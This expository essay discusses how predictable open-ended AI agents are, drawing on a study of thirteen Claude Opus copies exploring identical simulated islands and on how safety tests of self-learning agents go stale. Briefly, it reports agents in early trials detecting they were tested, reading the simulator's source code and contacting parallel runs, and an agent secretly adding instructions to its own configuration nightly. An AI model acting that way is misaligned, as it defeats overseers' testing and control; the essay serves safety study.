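In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) describe a tension between creativity and control. An engineer who wants a better image classifier can reward accuracy directly, but one who wants a system to invent things nobody has thought of can only set up incentives and surroundings that might lead to inventions. They compare the second engineer to an economic regulator or a research funder.

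What a designer hopes for, what the system explicitly rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue can all differ. In biological evolution, the explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce, but people pursue food and sex for their own sake and use birth control. Someone who knew only the explicit incentive would not have predicted this behavior.

They doubt that anyone can use the starting conditions of such a process to predict its products in detail, but think it may have regularities at a higher level. The evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc and did nothing about the problem they were meant to solve.

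Ecoffet and colleagues proposed measuring predictability by running a system for a fixed time, splitting it into copies with different random seeds, and seeing how far the copies diverge. If the copies stay similar, one of them is a good predictor of the others.

### Thirteen copies on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, ran an experiment much like this one, except that their copies separated at the start. Thirteen copies of Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, each spent 30 hours controlling a body alone on identical simulated islands, and nobody gave them a task.

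The island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of various heights, the tallest of which was called the Spire. An agent received a text description of every object's position and could move, jump and stop, as well as pick up, place and throw objects. Throwing the rock hard enough produced new cubes. The researchers had built in this feature to see whether agents would find it.

Every hour, the software restored the island and cleared the model's working context. Only the agent's own files survived, including a log of events, a file of knowledge and techniques, and any programs it had written. The model's weights did not change, so anything the agent learned had to be in those files.

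The agents built towers, laid out patterns, invented versions of bowling and basketball, and tested the island's physics. They differed widely in which of these they did and when. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in hour 2 and the latest in hour 30. Four built a tower at least ten blocks high. Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform, but in each of 25 consecutive hours it drew a figure on the ground, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat.

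By hour 20, an observer could have forecast with some confidence that agent 12 would draw another figure in the next hour. The observer could also have ruled out the earlier figures, because the agent checked a list of them and chose something new, but could not have predicted from the list which figure came next. At the start, no one could have forecast that this copy would be the one to stay on the ground.

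### A throw the designers did not know about

Six agents discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it during a jump. The researchers had not known that their simulator allowed this. OpenAI's coding tool Codex had written the island's code and added a rule that nobody had asked for:

v_object = s·d + 6·u + 0.35·v_body

Here s is the speed of the throw (at most 10), d is its direction, u points straight up, and v_body is the velocity of the agent's body.

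Agent 1 found the effect in hour 6. It had already measured an upward throw while standing, which peaked at a height of 19.55. It then threw a block upward while jumping, expected a peak of about 26, and saw 32.24. It suspected that the block had picked up some of the agent's upward speed, and predicted that a throw on the way down would peak lower than the standing throw. That throw peaked at 16.27, which is lower, as the formula implies.

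Anyone who read the code carefully could have predicted that the technique was possible, but not which agents would find it. Six of the 13 Opus agents found it, between hour 5 and hour 23. None of the 26 agents based on two smaller Claude models did, but they ran for only ten hours, by which time three of the Opus agents had found it.

### What the agents learned

Cloos and colleagues then gave each agent four tasks, with an hour and a fresh island for each task. They compared the agents with 13 others that had the same model and instructions but empty memory files.

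| | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Most five-block towers by one agent | 16 | 6 |
| Average number of objects placed on the Spire | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Failed to throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 | more than half |

The original twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so an agent that built more must have used the rock to make cubes. If experience made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as 8 against 2 about 4% of the time. On a fourth task, building the tallest single tower, the two groups did about equally well.

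Two of the experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, lower than any tower by an inexperienced agent. At least one experienced agent, Agent 7, did badly because it had wrongly recorded in its notes that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead.

Agent 12 made a similar error in its notes. It recorded as verified that a jump lifted it by only about 0.02 metres, called climbing a dead end and advised against trying it. The other agents climbed by combining a jump with a move. Like the adults in Liquin and Gopnik's game who stopped trying white blocks, Agent 12 avoided the experiment that would have corrected its belief.

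Agents sometimes corrected themselves. Agent 10 recorded 50 successful cycles of juggling in 2.4 seconds, then noticed that a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. It had been catching the blocks just after releasing them. It added a correction to its log, rewrote its instructions and repeated the test properly.

The researchers tested whether the notes caused the differences in skill by deleting every mention of one belief from each of three agents' files. They ran each version five times on every task.

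- Without its notes on making cubes with the rock, agent 2 built two towers on average instead of six. Its other scores did not change.
- Without the false belief about placing blocks, agent 7 built taller towers.
- Without its notes on throwing during a jump, agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the Spire. But it also got more objects onto the Spire when it could use any method, probably because it went back to placing them by hand.

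In the first two cases, someone who read the note could have predicted the effect of deleting it. The improvement in agent 1's other task would have been harder to predict. An agent can also relearn what was in a deleted note. One of the inexperienced agents discovered how to make cubes with the rock during its single hour on the tower task.

### Prompts, models and labels

The agents had no task, but an instruction file described each one as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Whenever an agent stopped, it automatically received a prompt to continue doing whatever it wanted. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about what a model would do without encouragement to explore.

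The researchers ran five more agents without the personality file and with a much shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This suggests that the description of a curious character was not essential to that range. But five runs are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and those agents still had the memory files, which included instructions to record techniques for later use.

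The model, or the software around it, seems to matter more. Five agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five using Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did a much narrower range of things. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported making a pattern on the ground. Each model ran inside its own company's coding assistant, so the model's effect can't be separated from the software's.

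Claude Opus 4.7, which controlled the agents, also labelled their activities by reading the transcripts and sorting each stretch of behaviour into a fixed list of categories. It may have relied too much on the agents' own descriptions, and a fixed list can hide differences between activities that share a label. The labels do not affect the scores on the four tasks or the recorded positions that show agent 12 stayed on the ground.

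The study also didn't include agents that spent 30 hours on an assigned task. Such agents might have diverged too, since their notes would also have recorded small differences in what they tried first. It is therefore unknown how much of the divergence came from the lack of a task.

*OpenLife* (2026) reports that six language-model agents running for a long time on the chat platform Discord also came to differ in their concerns and behaviour. They had talked with people and with one another, so they had different experiences to learn from. The island agents' divergence is more surprising because they began in identical surroundings.

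### What makes forecasts better

A designer can run many copies of an agent and count what they do. On the island, 12 of the 13 agents recorded the technique of jumping and moving together, and almost all learned to make cubes with the rock. From this, a designer could confidently expect a fourteenth copy to learn both. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) also found that, in 18 runs without a task, the agents' behaviour followed patterns that depended on the model and did not look like random exploration.

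Copies are less useful for ruling out rare events. If none of 13 copies does something harmful, the true chance of a copy doing so could still be as high as about 20%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 copies, again with none doing harm.

The length of the test matters too. Suppose each copy has a 6-in-13 chance of finding the jumping throw within 30 hours, as on the island. Five copies would all miss it about 5% of the time. If the designer stopped them after ten hours, when three of the 13 on the island had found it, all five would miss it about 27% of the time.

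Readable notes help a designer predict what a particular copy will do. Anyone who read agent 12's file could have predicted that it would not try to climb. But the island agents' files grew steadily and the agents rarely deleted anything, so a reader would have more to check each day. Notes can also be wrong about what the agent did, as agent 10's first juggling record was. An agent that learns by changing its weights, as the Absolute Zero models did, leaves no such notes.

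A curiosity reward that fades as an agent's uncertainty falls can also make the agent more predictable. Suppose an agent has 1.5 bits of uncertainty about lever C and runs an experiment only if it expects to gain at least 0.1 bits of information. It can't expect to gain more than 1.5 bits in total, so if its starting probabilities are right, it will run at most 15 experiments on average. The designer knows this limit before the first experiment.

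That forecast holds only if the set of hypotheses is limited. If there are always new things to learn, the agent's curiosity might not fade for a very long time. A designer who makes it fade anyway gives up some of the discoveries that open-ended systems are meant to produce. The island agents had no such limit, since an automatic message prompted them to continue whenever they stopped.

### Why safety tests age

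A safety test measures an agent as it is when it is tested. A fixed model without memory stays the same after deployment, although its surroundings may differ from those in the test. A self-directed learner also changes itself after the test, so it can acquire skills, beliefs and habits that the test never measured.

Suppose a designer had put something fragile on top of the Spire, at a height of 20, and relied on that height to protect it from thrown blocks. Agent 1's standing throw peaked at 19.55, so a test in hour 4 would have shown the object to be safe. Two hours later, the agent could throw a block above 32.

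Repeating the same test would not have revealed the danger, because a standing throw still peaked at 19.55. The designer would have needed an open-ended test, such as asking the agent to get a block onto the Spire by any method. Tests of a self-directed learner have to allow for methods the agent has discovered but the testers haven't.

A test also has to include the agent's memory. Several models that Shao and colleagues tested behaved unsafely only when they could use records of earlier cases. Such a loss of safety also doesn't correct itself. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* tested household agents after every 20 steps of learning, and no model returned to its original level of safety.

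Frequent tests can still miss a slow decline if each one compares the agent only with its previous version. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that loses 1% of its safety compliance in each generation. After 50 generations it has lost about 40%, since 0.99^50 ≈ 0.61. Engineers who accept losses of up to 5% would never raise an alarm if they compared each generation only with the last, but would raise one at the sixth generation if they compared it with the original.

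A single 1% loss is also hard to detect. If an agent refuses 95% of harmful requests, a test with 500 requests has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a real loss of that size could easily be mistaken for chance variation. Comparing the agent with the original also helps with this, because the difference becomes large enough to detect as losses accumulate.

An agent that learns from experience may remember being tested and behave differently next time. In early trials on the island, before the researchers had properly isolated the agents, some worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing. Others read the island's source code or found parallel runs and began interacting with them.

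Engineers can keep the agent from learning about its tests by testing a copy of it, including its memory, and then deleting the copy. They still have to decide how often to test. Sheth and colleagues call for continuous evaluation, and cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file. Its user noticed the change in behaviour two weeks later. An agent like that needs a new test whenever its instructions change, without waiting for the next scheduled one.

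The surest way to keep a test result valid is to stop the agent from learning after it passes. Engineers could let it explore in a closed environment, freeze its weights and notes, test it and deploy only the frozen version. The agent would have to return to the closed environment to learn anything new, which would be slow and limit it to what that environment contains.
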